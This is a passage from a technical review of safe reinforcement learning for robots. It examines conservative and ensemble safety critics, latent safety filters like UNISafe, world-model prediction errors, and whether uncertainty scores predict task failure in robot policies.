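An engineer also can't check whether the conditions hold. The failure limit, the discount and the step limit are known settings, but A and Δ depend on the unknown true failure probabilities that the critic is meant to estimate. A is also a worst case over all states, including ones the robot has never reached. To measure Δ directly, the engineer would have to return the robot to the same situations many times, let it fail and count the failures. The proof's bound on ζ contains a constant with no stated value.

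Another of their theorems concerns the total number of failures during training. If the failure limit shrinks at a suitable rate, the total grows at most in proportion to

√(number of states × number of actions × number of steps)

This square-root bound on failures grows more slowly than the number of steps, but it is larger than the number of steps when there are more combinations of state and action than steps. The bound is then uninformative, because the robot can't fail more than once per step. This is the case for a robot with a camera, which has far more possible images than it will ever take steps.

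### Fewer failures, but still some

The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. In two tasks, a point or a car had to cross a maze without spending too long in traps. In another two, a robot arm had to push a block across a table, in one case without toppling it and in the other without letting it leave a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling.

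The conservative critic reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the robots did the tasks about as well or better. One comparison method, which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also brought failures close to zero eventually but took longer.

Failures continued even with the limit set to zero. Some were unavoidable, because the critic can learn to recognize failure only from failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the critic's errors early in training. The walking robot had to start from a controller that could already stand. The researchers say the method will fail without such help on tasks where staying stable is this difficult.

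They reported rewards and failures but did not compare the critic's estimates with the true failure rates, so it is unclear whether the critic overestimated risk in the situations where that mattered. Low failure rates wouldn't settle this, because a robot that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk out of 100 can benefit from a good ranking even if every estimate is wrong.

The results for different values of α give another reason to doubt that overestimation explains the improvement. The paper reports nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although α controls how much the critic overestimates the chance of failure. It does not report a test with α at zero, which would have left an ordinary critic in an otherwise identical system.

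*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* includes a more direct test, which compares ways of training a critic on two simple systems whose safe states are known exactly: a particle that has to stay on a short stretch of line, and a car that has to reach a circle while moving at constant speed. The conservative critic overestimated risk, as intended. But it consistently had a lower AUROC for ranking unsafe states above safe ones than an ordinary critic trained with the Bellman update.

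The researchers tried four values of α for the conservative critic, from 0.01 to 5, and the smallest worked best. In this experiment, making a critic more cautious made it worse at identifying danger, but the experiment used only small networks and data from a random policy, and it compared only the critics, not complete systems.

A third critic in the same test scored close to 1 on both systems. It learned from the distance to failure, using an update like the one in Seo and colleagues' filter. This gave it more information than the other critics, which learned only from whether a failure had occurred. For a car with distance sensors, these distances may be easier to collect than examples of crashes.

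### Using several critics

An ensemble of critics bases its caution on disagreement. Suppose four critics, trained from different random starting points, put the risk of a pull at 2%, 3%, 3% and 12%. Their average is 5%, and their standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses an upper confidence bound:

cautious estimate = average + k × standard deviation

With k = 1, this gives about 9%, and with k = 2 about 13%. For reward, or for the probability of staying safe, the pessimistic choice is a *lower* confidence bound, because low values are bad. Using the wrong bound makes the robot optimistic instead of cautious. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a lower bound on cost, which would turn 5% into about 1%, to encourage exploration.

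*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four estimates, which would be 12% here. It describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely.

In practice, an ensemble differs from Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method in states that the robot has never visited. An engineer can calculate the critics' disagreement for any observation, including a leaning tower, whereas the conservative objective has no term for that state. Critics trained only on upright towers may well disagree about a leaning one, but nothing in their training forces them to.

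SEVI tries to get a separate measure of uncertainty from one network. Besides the estimated risk, the critic outputs the strength of the evidence for it, ν, and two numbers, a and b, that describe the noise in its training targets. The uncertainty is

b / (ν × (a − 1))

so doubling the evidence halves the uncertainty. Training penalises the network for reporting strong evidence where its prediction is wrong. If either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy takes over, which the robot has learned from people steering it away from near-failures.

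Shithil and Liu report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events in two simulated tasks and the real USB task than with methods that switch to recovery on estimated risk alone. But the penalty for misplaced evidence applies only to recorded experience, so whether the evidence drops in a state outside that experience again depends on how the network generalises.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that overestimating cost discourages exploration, which helps in dangerous regions but can hold back learning elsewhere. It therefore adjusts how strongly it corrects for underestimation during training. The critic may not be the best place for pessimism, since in *SHAPO* (2026) making the policy's updates pessimistic improved safe exploration more than doing the same to the critic.

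### Disagreement before a failure

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied how an ensemble of critics behaves shortly before an accident. They used two simulated systems, a cart balancing a pole and a drone, in which doing nothing soon leads to failure. They first trained a safety policy to keep the system stable. While a second policy then learned to reach target positions, the safety policy took over whenever its critics indicated too much risk.

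Each of the five critics predicted a range of possible outcomes, and the system based its decision on the worst 10%. For the cart, it measured risk mainly as the number of steps the safety policy would need to return the cart to a stable state. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues noticed that the critic tends to rate unrecoverable states near the boundary as recoverable, because the true number jumps from finite to infinite there, while a neural network's output changes smoothly. They added a measure of distance from failure to counteract this.

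The cart experiment used four safety policies, trained identically except for the random seed, in three runs of 500,000 steps each. One policy made no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst made more than 25. The drone made at most seven mistakes in a run. All these figures are far below those of an ordinary learner without a safety policy. But testing only the best policy would have given an engineer a very misleading idea of how safe the method is.

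Every time the cart failed, the safety policy was already in control, so the switch had come too late. In an episode described as typical, the critics disagreed sharply just before the failure, probably because the second policy had taken the cart into states that the safety policy had rarely encountered in training.

The switching rule ignored disagreement among the critics, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest that future versions should take it into account. Their evidence is limited because it comes from runs that had already ended in failure. They do not report how often the critics disagreed as sharply without an accident, so the false-alarm rate of a warning based on disagreement is unknown. In the example, disagreement also rose and fell as control passed between the two policies, which suggests that some alarms would be false.

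Lowering the threshold so that the safety policy took over at an estimated 30 steps from stability prevented the cart's mistakes with every seed, without using disagreement, but the cart reached few of its targets. Taking over at 70 steps and handing back control at 30 was the best compromise, though the cart still reached only about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for the ordinary learner. For the drone, using different thresholds for taking over and handing back control gave worse results, so the best rule for one robot may not suit another.

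### Comparing critics with outcomes

Jang and colleagues argue that most learned safety critics are not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe. They propose learning two quantities that are mathematically tied to it. For a fixed policy, and under fairly mild conditions, the chance of surviving t steps from state x is eventually close to

constant × φ(x) × rᵗ

The rate r is the same for every starting state. If r is 0.999, the robot's chance of having survived falls by about 0.1% with each further step. The value φ(x) depends on the starting state x, and a state with twice the φ of another gives the robot twice the chance of surviving a long run. This avoids giving every state the same value, but a network still has to learn both r and φ from data.

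*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that predicted future safety costs for a simulated four-legged robot. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.773 with the costs that followed. The 10% of states that the critic rated riskiest had 6.88 times the overall rate of collisions within the next two seconds.

The critic ranks states well, but it may not do so well enough for a safety filter. The 10% of states it rated riskiest contained about 69% of those that led to a collision, so a filter that intervened only in those states would have missed the other 31% or so. Many of its interventions might also have been unnecessary. Averaged over the possible thresholds, the share of alarms followed by a collision was only about eight percentage points higher than it would be for random alarms. Ovinnikov and colleagues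 used the critic to choose training conditions rather than to intervene, and a ranking is more useful for that purpose.

Their tests on real robots also illustrate how much the definition of failure affects what a robot learns to avoid. The safety cost included contact with the lower legs but not the feet. After training with the critic's predictions, the robot hit its lower legs on a step in 10.7 of every 100 crossings, compared with 29.0 after training that favoured conditions where the robot was improving fastest. But its feet scuffed the step about twice as often as they did after the other training.

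Other checks measure how early a critic warns of failure. For a simulated legged robot on flat ground, the critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicted failures about 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for an earlier fall predictor of mostly similar accuracy. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. These averages exclude failures that the critic did not predict.

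Shithil and Liu report that their critic's uncertainty was better calibrated than that of an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. That comparison doesn't measure how far off the estimates are near the limit at which a robot would act. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested its critic on the actions its policies carried out and found that the critic had classified a non-negligible fraction of the unsafe ones as safe.

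## Safety filters that treat unknown outcomes as unsafe

Training a critic to overestimate danger doesn't ensure caution in states missing from the data, such as a leaning tower. A safety filter can address those states more directly by counting them as failures. UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built for the Jenga arm, does this.

### Learning what is still avoidable

The safety value in UNISafe comes from *reachability analysis*, a part of control theory that identifies the states from which a system can still avoid failure. If engineers know the equations of motion and can describe the state with a few numbers, a computer can calculate the value at every point on a grid. A car described by its position and heading needs 125,000 points at 50 per dimension. UNISafe internally represents the arm's observations with 1,536 numbers, which is too many for a grid.

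A *latent safety filter* learns the value inside a world model instead ("latent" refers to the world model's internal code). Training starts from a recorded observation and lets a safety policy try out actions for up to 30 simulated steps. A classifier, trained on frames that people have labelled, supplies the failure score ℓ(z). Training moves the safety value V toward a discounted version of the earlier formula:

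(1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. The discount γ rises during training from 0.85 to 0.9999, so failures further ahead come to count almost fully.

This produces a value and a safety policy, which takes over whenever the filter rejects the task policy's action. The robot can learn both without knocking down any more real towers, but the value can only be as good as the simulator's predictions.

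### Impossible escapes

The training rule makes errors like the simulated car's jump out of a forbidden region worse. It takes the maximum over actions, so it gives an impossible escape from danger the same weight as a real one.

Researchers call this *hallucination*, meaning that the predicted images look plausible but depart from what would really happen. *MEND* (2026) defines it relative to the environment's true dynamics, however realistic the images look. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found several forms of hallucination. Sometimes the model redrew an unfamiliar maze with walls from a maze in its training data. Sometimes its prediction barely changed when the action did. It also predicted impossible events similar to the car's jump, such as the ball in Pong reappearing in play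 after a point.

Hallucinations were concentrated where training data were sparse. Three uncertainty scores, none of which needed labelled failures, each had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video. These results support the premise of UNISafe, although all the tasks were simulated.

### Counting uncertainty as failure

UNISafe measures uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks that run beside the world model, ten for the car and five for the arm. Each network predicts the next state as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The variance represents randomness that the network expects, which is aleatoric uncertainty. To isolate epistemic uncertainty, Seo and colleagues use the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

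u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

Here H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, −log ∫ p(x)² dx. The calculation has the same form as the one for two models that disagree about a sticking block, but uses a different entropy. This entropy has an exact formula for bell curves, so the robot does not have to estimate the score from random samples.

For example, suppose two networks predict how far a block will slide. Their means differ by d, and both expect a standard deviation of s. The score is then

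u = −log [ (1 + exp(−d² / 4s²)) / 2 ]

If the mean predictions differ by 2 mm and s is 1 mm, u is 0.38. If s is 4 mm, u is only 0.03, because the 2 mm difference is small compared with the randomness that both networks predict. A score based only on the difference between the means would be the same in both cases.

Conformal prediction on held-out runs sets a threshold ε for this score. For Jenga, 30 runs were available for this. UNISafe then replaces the failure score with

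min { ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. Because the safety value looks ahead, it also becomes negative in states from which every path leads to a failure or to an unpredictable transition. The filter can therefore overrule a twisting pull while a straight one is still available. An alarm that only checked the current image would have to wait until the tower had twisted.

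An extended version of the rule halts the robot if even the safety policy's action has an uncertainty above the threshold. In a Jenga demonstration, the system kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data.

Lyapunov density models (2022) and in-distribution barrier functions (2023) were earlier attempts to keep a robot within the states its data cover. Seo and colleagues object that such earlier methods either count only safe runs as familiar or lack a calibrated threshold. UNISafe also learns from recorded failures, so it can treat a state as both familiar and unsafe.

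### The car and the threshold

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a car whose true safe states they could calculate. The training data contained 1,000 runs, none of which entered the forbidden area. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones.

These results depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised from 93% to 85%. The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, so the higher threshold would also have satisfied it. The good result at the calibrated threshold is therefore an experimental finding about this car.

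A detector that estimated how common each predicted state was in the training data recognised only 56% of unsafe states. It recognised 87% when it also took the action into account. Including the action helps because the car's new position looks ordinary after an impossible jump, and only the transition to it is strange.

In another version, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data contained 1,000 expert runs and 50 random ones. A filter that used only known failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the safety policy kept the car safe 63% of the time without the uncertainty score and 82% with it. Across all starting positions from which the car could avoid failure, the figures were 98% and 97%, so the score helped only in hard cases.

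The benefit also disappeared as the data improved. With 500 random runs, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 97%. In this task, the uncertainty score helped only when the robot had too few examples of failure.

### Pulling out the middle block

In a more realistic simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, and Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starts.

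| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 1% | 71% | 14% |
| Conservative loss, recorded data | 33% | 4% | 63% | 2% |
| Conservative loss, world model | 41% | 12% | 47% | 55% |
| Total uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |

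UNISafe halved the failure rate and had the highest success rate. The paper also reports that it had the lowest failure rate, but the variant that used total uncertainty, which does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, failed slightly less often. With 1,000 starts, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the difference in unfinished runs is much too large to be.

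Whether UNISafe or the total-uncertainty variant is better depends on how much worse a failure is than an unfinished run. If a failure is F times as bad, the average penalty per run is 0.20F + 0.08 for UNISafe and 0.18F + 0.28 for the variant. On these figures, UNISafe is better if F is below 10, and the variant is better if F is above 10. F is probably below 10 for a robot handling wooden blocks, but it may be higher for a robot handling glassware near a child.

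The uncertainty score helped with other task policies too. When a diffusion policy proposed the actions, the filter that used only known failures raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15%, although 28% of runs went unfinished. When Seo and colleagues varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the original policy failed 52% of the time without a filter, 49% with the known-failures filter, and 22% with UNISafe.

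### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

The two conservative filters in the table test whether training the safety value to be pessimistic can replace the ensemble. They lower the estimated safety of actions that the data do not support, much as the critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues raises their estimated risk. One filter learned only from recorded transitions and failed 33% of the time, slightly more than the filter that used known failures alone. The other also trained in the world model. It overrode 55% of the actions, yet the robot failed as often as it did with no filter.

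Seo and colleagues attribute this to the conservative loss, which distorts the safety value. Once the loss lowers some values, zero no longer marks the boundary beyond which failure is unavoidable. They used calibration data to choose a better cutoff, but a new cutoff can only correct a shift that is about the same everywhere. If the loss lowers the value of an unusual but safe pull below that of a common dangerous one, no single cutoff will separate them.

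The filter trained in the world model is the more informative comparison, because the other filter lacked both the uncertainty estimate and the simulated training, and either absence could explain its failures. The results come from one simulated task, and a different degree of pessimism might have worked better. Still, they are consistent with the racing experiment in which a conservative critic ranked unsafe states less accurately than an ordinary one.

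A task policy trained with an uncertainty penalty in its reward failed in 63% of runs by itself and in 26% with the UNISafe filter checking its actions, so the penalty didn't replace the filter. A large enough expected gain can outweigh a penalty in the reward, whereas the filter's threshold applies regardless of the gain.

### Fifty replayed collapses

In the main quantitative test on a real arm, Seo and colleagues took 50 recorded runs in which the Jenga tower had fallen and replayed the commands through each filter. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with UNISafe and in 82% with the known-failures filter. They had given the known-failures filter a larger safety margin to make the comparison fair. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, and the known-failures filter overrode 8%.

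The gap is far too large to be chance, but every recorded run ended in a collapse, so an arm that never moved would have scored perfectly. UNISafe allowed about four in five actions, so it was not just freezing the arm. However, we cannot tell from the replays how often it would have interrupted a pull that was going well.

The layout of the tower was also nearly the same throughout. Seo and colleagues say that the world model cannot reliably filter actions on towers with entirely different layouts, although it can detect that they are unfamiliar. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state. If the arm's first image showed a badly leaning tower, the filter could therefore be expected at best to halt the arm, not to save the tower.

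### Confident and wrong

A filter that relies on disagreement gives no warning when all its networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary runs, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Every network in UNISafe's ensemble had learned the ordinary speed, so they agreed on the wrong position. The disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

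Errors can also build up unnoticed inside a long simulated run. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated movement tasks to test the type of world model found in UNISafe. When a run began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level as the predictions drifted back toward familiar states. Meanwhile, the predicted body position moved further from the true one. In runs that began in familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

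The first of these patterns is less damaging to UNISafe than it looks because the safety value keeps the worst step of a path, so even a brief spike in uncertainty counts as a failure. Runs that start familiar and gradually go wrong are the greater problem because they may not contain a spike.

These results are compatible with the strong correlation that Hansen and Wang found. Hansen and Wang compared many short sequences from different tasks, whereas Berger and colleagues followed the error as each run got longer. A score can be higher on tasks that a model predicts badly without rising as a particular prediction gets worse.

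### Learning from prediction errors

Cao and Bansal propose a filter that becomes more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been wrong. At each step it compares the state that the model predicted, ẑ, with the state z that it infers after the new image arrives:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses past errors to set a radius q around its next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to decide whether to override the action:

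cautious value = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of the next prediction

If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost normally. When the car reached the slippery area, the model's error jumped, the radius grew and the cautious value fell, so the safety policy steered the car away in time.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius, with the aim that errors exceed it in about one step in five. A cap calculated from held-out runs keeps the search from moving too far from the prediction. The radius starts at the cap because the filter has no recent errors to base it on yet.

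The accompanying guarantee is weak. It limits how often the error exceeds the search radius, but not how often the robot fails. For a run of 100 steps with the settings used in the simulated arm task, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps, and even this limit holds with only 95% probability. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts changing the robot's actions.

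The experiments are more persuasive. In the simulated task, an arm had to carry a globe to a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. Cao and Bansal then made the model less accurate by changing its time step or feeding it old images. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished.

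The task on a real robot arm was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions through four filters, for a total of 480 runs. The successful runs let them check whether a filter spoiled good actions, which they could not do with the Jenga replays.

All four filters rescued many of the failed runs under normal conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but the other two rescued few. When the images were delayed by ten frames, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other three filters rescued half as many runs as the new one. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed low, probably because old images of an ordinary scene still look familiar.

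The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for an arm running at 15 steps per second. Its main weakness is that it reacts to errors that have already happened. If a block with a hidden crack behaves normally until the tower gives way, the first large prediction error comes with the collapse.

### Hazards that the code leaves out

Neither filter can respond to a hazard that is missing from the world model's internal code until the hazard affects something else. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The camera images showed the block, but a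 filter that read the world model's code made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

As with feature collapse in a policy, no calculation on the code can recover information missing from the code. Adding networks to an ensemble would not help, because they would all receive the same incomplete input.

Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using recorded hazards so that the filter would accept only about 2% of them. This calibration hid the problem, because the filter met the target overall while accepting 15% of the hazards that the block caused. It offset these errors by being stricter in other situations, and as a result it refused 30% of all safe actions. With a separate encoder trained only to predict safety, the filter accepted 3% of the hazards that the block caused and refused 16% of safe actions.

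Adding safety labels to the world model's own training, as UNISafe does, changed little in this experiment. This result may overstate the problem for UNISafe, because its world model must also reconstruct the camera images and is therefore more likely to retain a visible block. The experiment covered one maze and one kind of world model.

### Familiar actions with random results

An action can also be familiar but still risky because its result depends on chance. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how much oil is under it. The members of an ensemble trained on plenty of data will predict similar odds, so epistemic uncertainty is low. Earlier latent filters, including UNISafe, use the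 average predicted safety, which can look acceptable even when one of the likely outcomes is a failure.

Their newer filter trains an additional network to find the worst plausible outcome, while the safety policy learns to cope with it. In tests on a simulated car pushed off course by random disturbances, the failure rate was 2.1%, compared with 21.8% for a filter that used average outcomes. In tests on a real robot arm, modelling the worst plausible outcomes reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

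This method instead penalises predicted states that look unfamiliar. Without the penalty, the network that searches for bad outcomes could produce impossible ones, such as the car suddenly appearing inside an obstacle, and make every action look unsafe to the filter.

### Unfamiliar and harmless

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and avoid states that are unfamiliar but safe. In the simulated vase task, UNISafe's uncertainty score repeatedly crossed its threshold, and the safety policy kept taking over until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the task's varied contacts and large range of possible movements made the networks disagree more often. Their own filter, which doesn't avoid states just because they are unfamiliar, could let the arm back away from the vase and then return control to the task policy. However, it also left more runs unfinished when the world model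 was less accurate.

Seo and colleagues encountered the problem in their car experiment. After avoiding the obstacle in the centre, the car could leave the mapped area. It was safe there, but the world model had no data. Treating the area outside the map as a failure would have taught the filter to block successful escapes. They therefore switched off the uncertainty penalty there during training, using the car's true position to tell when it had left the map. They could do this only because they already knew the area was harmless.

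## Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure

It is safest to stop a robot arm from toppling a block tower before the arm moves. The argument for caution assumes that the robot's uncertainty rises with the danger reliably enough to guide its actions. Researchers have tested a narrower version of this assumption, in which the only danger is that the robot fails its task. They compute an uncertainty score from the first camera images, let the robot try the task regardless of the score, and check whether attempts with higher scores fail more often.

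### Predicting which tasks will fail

Römer and colleagues tested velocity-field disagreement, their comparison of two policies, on ten simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. They first trained SmolVLA on 1,437 demonstrations of 30 other tasks and three of the ten. They included the three because SmolVLA had failed at all ten when trained only on the other 30, and they wanted some tasks that it could do and some that it couldn't. They then added five randomly chosen demonstrations of the ten tasks in each of 15 rounds.

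Over these rounds, they compared each task's average uncertainty score on its starting images with the policy's success rate on that task. They used the Spearman correlation with its sign reversed, so 1 means that success always fell as uncertainty rose. Velocity-field disagreement averaged 0.71. The best of six other scores, the spread of a bell curve fitted to the two policies' actions, reached 0.62, and action-chunk entropy reached 0.31. Two scores from the language side of SmolVLA, which measure how well the network predicts its own input, were close to zero.

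Velocity-field disagreement also did best on two larger policies, though less well than on SmolVLA. Its correlation with failure was 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, which also predicts video. For FastWAM, action-chunk entropy had a correlation of −0.29, so the policy tended to do better on tasks where its actions varied more.

In a further test, the researchers kept the scenes the same and reworded the instructions, departing further from the original each time. Velocity-field disagreement tracked the changes in success more consistently than the other scores did. The researchers acknowledge that a scene can look simple and still be hard for the policy, for instance because of complicated contact between objects. A tightly wedged block in an upright tower would be an example.

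### Counting demonstrations

Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code and three random seeds and added their two kernel heads, which measure how far an observation is from the demonstrations. They calculated the correlations before the first round and after the tenth, then averaged the two.

| Score | Policies needed | Original correlation | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
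| Spread of a bell curve fitted to both policies' actions | 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Distance between the policies' actions | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Velocity difference at one late step | 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Entropy of predicted input tokens | 1 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Perplexity of the instruction | 1 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Context head | 1 | – | 0.77 |
| Decoder head | 1 | – | 0.75 |
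| Number of demonstrations | none | – | 0.82 |

The score in the last row doesn't use the robot's camera images. It is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of demonstrations of the task in the training data, and it predicted success at least as well as any score the networks computed. The gap between 0.82 and 0.77 means little, since each correlation rests on ten tasks and the count's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.18 across seeds. Still, none of the uncertainty scores predicted success clearly better than the count.

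The experiment's design partly explains this. Before the first round, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of its runs on the three tasks with demonstrations and almost never on the other seven. A score that only separated these two groups of tasks would have a correlation of about 0.80 or more. At that stage, the correlations were 0.83 for velocity-field disagreement, 0.84 and 0.86 for the kernel heads, and 0.94 for the count.

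After ten rounds, every task had some demonstrations and the contrast was weaker. The correlations fell to 0.69 for the context head, 0.66 for velocity-field disagreement and 0.64 for the decoder head, and they varied a lot between seeds. The count's correlation fell to about 0.70, which was still comparable to the others.

Keller and colleagues also compared how closely each of the nine scores followed the number of demonstrations with how closely it followed success. Scores that followed the number of demonstrations more closely also predicted success better. The correlation between these two sets of correlations was above 0.99 before the first round and 0.94 after the tenth. Most of the correlation between the scores and success across tasks therefore comes from coverage.

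That is still useful to a robot, because nobody can look up a demonstration count for a kitchen it has never seen. It can also help an engineer decide what to demonstrate next. When Keller and colleagues used the context head to choose 75 demonstrations, the policy's success rate reached 65.7%, compared with 54.7% when they chose at random. Choosing by velocity-field disagreement gave 61.9%. Some of the context head's gain may come from avoiding repeats, since all 75 of its selections were new to the policy, compared with only about 46 of the random ones.

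### Different starts of the same task

A robot arm trained on Jenga needs to estimate which towers are likely to fall. The number of Jenga demonstrations in its training data can't distinguish them, because it is the same for every tower. To separate differences between scenes from luck, Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 standard starting scenes per task.

Before the first round, differences between tasks explained 71% to 76% of the variation in outcomes, while repeatable differences between starts of the same task explained only 3% to 7%. After ten rounds, tasks explained 27% to 37% and starts explained 20% to 25%. The remaining 44% was variation between runs from the same start, which no score computed from the starting image can predict.

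Within a task, the scores predicted failure little better than chance. Their AUROC for ranking failed attempts above successful ones was 0.61 for the decoder head, 0.57 for the context head, 0.55 for velocity-field disagreement and 0.54 for the bell-curve score. The entropy-based scores were near or below 0.5.

Luck doesn't fully explain these low figures. Within a task, roughly a third of the variation was repeatable. The share would be the same if half of the starts failed 79% of the time and the other half 21%. A score that identified the hard starts perfectly would then have an AUROC of 0.79. The real distribution of difficulty was surely less tidy, but a ceiling of around 0.8 is still well above 0.61.

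The two kinds of score also ranked the starts differently by uncertainty. Across all tasks, the rankings from the context head and velocity-field disagreement had a correlation of 0.81 before the first round and 0.59 after the tenth, but only about 0.26 within tasks. Outcomes were too noisy to show which ranking was more useful.

Keller and colleagues then tested whether the scores could be used to decide when to hand control to a stronger policy, which had trained on all the tasks and succeeded in about 80% of runs. They rated each score on a scale where 0 is as good as handing over at random and 1 is as good as choosing with hindsight. Across all tasks, the kernel heads and velocity-field disagreement got ratings between 0.48 and 0.51, and the count got 0.52. Within tasks, after ten rounds, the best of them got 0.11. A ranking based on a single trial run of each policy from each start got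 0.27, even though single runs are very unreliable.

### Changing the scene on purpose

The standard starting scenes differ only slightly, so they are a poor test of whether a score can be used to detect unfamiliar scenes. Keller and colleagues therefore trained new policies on all 379 demonstrations of the ten tasks and altered the starting scenes in 17 ways. The average AUROC for distinguishing altered scenes from normal ones was 0.86 for the decoder head, 0.81 for the context head and 0.80 for velocity-field disagreement.

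The scores detected rewritten instructions and a blacked-out wrist camera almost perfectly, but they were worse at detecting physical changes to the scene. When the object the robot had to pick up was rotated by 90 degrees, the AUROC was 0.66 for the decoder head and 0.59 for velocity-field disagreement. When another object stood right next to it, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.65.

These figures cover only detection. The researchers also ran the policy from altered scenes to measure how the changes affected its success. Changes that were easier to detect generally reduced success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79 depending on the score. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity and failure are related, at least for the changes they chose.

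How well a change was detected did not always match how much it reduced success. A head that read only the wrist camera detected mild image noise with an AUROC of 0.82, but the noise did not reduce success. Some changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the policy fail every time. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points. All three whole-policy scores missed or barely detected the 3-centimetre error in the reported position of the gripper, so they would give little warning if such an error caused a failure.

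How strange a change looks to a person would be a poor guide to how much it lowers the policy's success rate. The policy succeeded 79% of the time on unaltered scenes. Replacing the names of objects with synonyms cut this to 27%, and a strong paraphrase of the instruction cut it to 13%. The policy never succeeded when the wrist image was black. Unfamiliar wording would probably lower the success rate far less in a policy that ignores its instructions, like the one in *LIBERO-PRO*.

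Römer and colleagues found a similar range with a different set of changes. Their SmolVLA policies also succeeded 79% of the time on the normal tasks. Success fell to 64% when the layout of the objects changed, 60% with different lighting, 55% with a different background and 39% when the arm started in a different position. Sensor noise reduced it to 37%, camera changes to 34% and changes to the instruction to 6%. Noise halved success in these tests but was harmless in the other group's, so knowing the kind of change isn't enough to predict how much success will fall.

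### Why the predictions improved

Keller and colleagues then ran the policy from a mixture of normal scenes and 12 alterations, and again measured how well the scores predicted failure within each task. The AUROC was 0.79 for the decoder head, 0.76 for the context head and 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement. None had exceeded 0.61 on the standard scenes.

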